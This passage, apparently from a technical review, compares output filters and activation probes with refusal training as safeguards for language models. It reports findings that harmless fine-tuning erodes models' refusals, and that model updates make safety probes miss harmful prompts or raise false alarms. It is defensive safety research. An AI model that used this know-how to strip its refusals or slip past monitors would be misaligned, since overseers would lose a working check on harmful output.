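A generator trained this way learns its policy during training, so a revised policy needs new examples and another round of training. After deliberative alignment, for example, the model applies rules that are no longer in its prompt. The developer could put the new rules in the prompt instead. General models such as Llama-3.3 were good at spotting violations of a written policy, which suggests this could work, but spotting a violation in someone else's conversation is easier than avoiding one while a user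 is pressing for it.

### How harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

Some companies host a model and let customers fine-tune it on their own data. This can undo part of the model's safety training, even if the data contains nothing harmful.

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B originally refused to explain how to rob a bank. It started writing a plan after 200 training steps on 1,600 ordinary instructions, but still refused when given the same amount of training on mathematics problems instead.

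Fine-tuning on general instructions weakened refusals the most, while fine-tuning on mathematics or medical questions usually had little effect. In the runs that weakened Llama's refusals, its rate of complying with harmful requests rose from 0.7% to between 34% and 84%. Runs that differed only in their random seed could end up 26 percentage points apart, so the company can learn little about one customer's model by testing another's.

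Fine-tuning the generator doesn't change a separate text filter, so the filter still works. But if fine-tuning removes most of the generator's own protection, the filter has more harmful answers to catch. Suppose it misses 10% of them. If the generator complies with 0.7% of harmful requests, 0.07% of harmful requests get an answer past the filter. If the generator complies with 59%, 5.9% do. The filter is as accurate as before, but harmful answers get through about 84 times as often.

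The generator may still recognise the requests it no longer refuses. Cao and colleagues trained probes on the original models to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. They placed one probe at the last token of the request and another just before the answer, after the formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. The results depended heavily on the position:

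| | Probe at the end of the request | Probe just before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests missed after fine-tuning had weakened refusals | at most 3% | 39% (median) |
| Harmful requests from other sources missed, before fine-tuning | 49–73% | 1–3% |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking requests flagged, before fine-tuning | 1–6% | 47–83% |

The first row shows that the models' activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones, even in a model that complied with 92% of the harmful ones. The activations just before the answer had changed, most of all for the requests that the models went on to answer. Probes show only what information is present, and the experiment doesn't establish that this change caused the models to refuse less often.

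The other rows show that stability alone is not a good enough reason to choose a probe position. With its original threshold, the probe at the end of the request missed about half or more of the harmful requests from unfamiliar sources. The probe just before the answer caught nearly all of them but also flagged many harmless requests that models tend to refuse. This second probe seems to measure how inclined the generator is to refuse, so it is a poor backup for the generator's refusals.

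### Why a probe may need refitting

An activation probe is fitted to one generator's activations, so updating the generator can make the probe misread the new activations, even when the generator still represents the same information.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small models and tested them after twelve kinds of update. After fine-tuning, the chance that a probe scored a random positive example above a random negative one fell by at least 0.05 in 43–54% of cases, and nearly 14% of the probes became too inaccurate to use. After quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, the chance fell by that much in at most 3.3% of cases. Probes for private information were affected most, and probes for unsafe requests that resemble safe ones were affected least.

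Shire and Kim show that a probe can fail after the model changes, even if it ranks prompts as well as before. They set thresholds for a 1% false-alarm rate and then replaced the model with a newer public version. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 tests and at least halved in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the probe's ability to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones barely changed.

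A simple model explains how this can happen. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the false-alarm rate is

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau - \mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point. A rate of 1% puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 above the new mean, and the rate becomes 15%. Harmful prompts have moved up by the same amount, so the ranking is unchanged. The updates that Shire and Kim studied also changed the spread of the scores, and a model that used both the mean and the spread came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in about 90% of 63 later tests.

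In the one case where false alarms fell sharply, detection of harmful prompts fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. Users wouldn't complain about such a change, so the developer might not notice it. Scoring a stored set of harmless prompts after each update takes little effort and helps guard against this. In an earlier set of tests, this kind of check flagged 92% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, while a check on ranking flagged 2%.

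The change in activations doesn't affect a text filter, but the same score can still mean something different for a new generator's answers, as Liu and colleagues found with Llama Guard 2. A developer can keep the filter after changing the generator, but should check its threshold again.

### Repairing a filter and repairing a generator

Resetting a filter's threshold is the repair that takes the least work. When Shire and Kim did this using 1,000 stored harmless prompts, the false-alarm rate returned to within 2% of its target in all nine tests, which covered seven model updates. The reset required no new labels, but it couldn't improve the probe, which then caught between 35% and 72% of harmful prompts.

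If the ranking has also deteriorated, the developer can run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and learn a mapping from the new activations to the old ones. In one set of tests, Duan found that this recovered at least half of the lost accuracy in all 111 damaged probes. Shire and Kim found that one version of the method still left the false-alarm rate well off target in every case, so the developer should also reset the threshold. Training a new probe recovered a median of 98% of the lost accuracy in Duan's tests, but it requires labelled examples.

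Repairing an output filter doesn't change what the generator writes, but retraining the generator might change anything it does, so the developer has to test its other abilities again. Training a small model needn't take much hardware or data. Kumar and colleagues used a single graphics card and about 11,000 pairs of answers, and scores on two general tests moved by about three points at most.

Finding suitable examples was harder. In one popular safety dataset, 82% of the answers labelled as better were themselves unsafe, because "better" meant only safer than the alternative. In another, 87% of the answers labelled as worse were safe but less helpful. Kumar and colleagues had to discard these pairs before training. These labels would also harm a filter trained on the data.

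The difference grows when a company hosts many customized models. One text filter can screen the output of all of them, and a fix to that filter covers every model. Generators that have lost their refusals must each be retrained, and each may need its own probe. The company could instead try to prevent the loss. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) proposes a fine-tuning method that reinforces refusals while the model learns its new task.

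Retraining carries risks for filters too. Many guard models are fine-tuned language models, and further fine-tuning might make them classify content less accurately, just as it weakens a chatbot's refusals. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) investigates this risk by training three guard models on 2,000 harmless instructions. A developer who retrains a filter to recognise a new kind of harmful content should therefore also test it on the kinds it was already trained to catch.

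If the generator often gives bad answers to a new kind of request, retraining it is still the better choice, because it may learn to give safe, helpful answers.

### Measuring which design is more stable

Researchers could compare the designs by starting with a filtered generator and a trained one that have the same rates of bad answers and over-refusal on ordinary traffic. They would then introduce one change at a time: an unfamiliar category of harm, a new language, much longer prompts, a higher share of harmful requests, harmless fine-tuning, a new base model or a revised policy. They would need to test the filtered system once with a text classifier and once with an activation probe, because fine-tuning affects the two very differently.

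After each change, and before any repairs, the researchers would count bad answers per thousand harmful requests and refusals per thousand harmless ones. Keeping these counts separate would prevent a shift in the mix of requests from looking like a change in the safeguard. Detecting a rise in refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 harmless requests before the change and 2,300 after it.

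Each team would then get the same amount of labeled data, computing and staff time to restore its system. The researchers would record how long the team took to notice the failure, how much of the original performance it recovered, and what else the repair changed. They would also repeat the fine-tuning with different seeds, because Cao and colleagues' results varied widely. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models should give most weight to the fine-tuning results, while one that offers a single model worldwide should give more weight to the results for new languages and unfamiliar harms.
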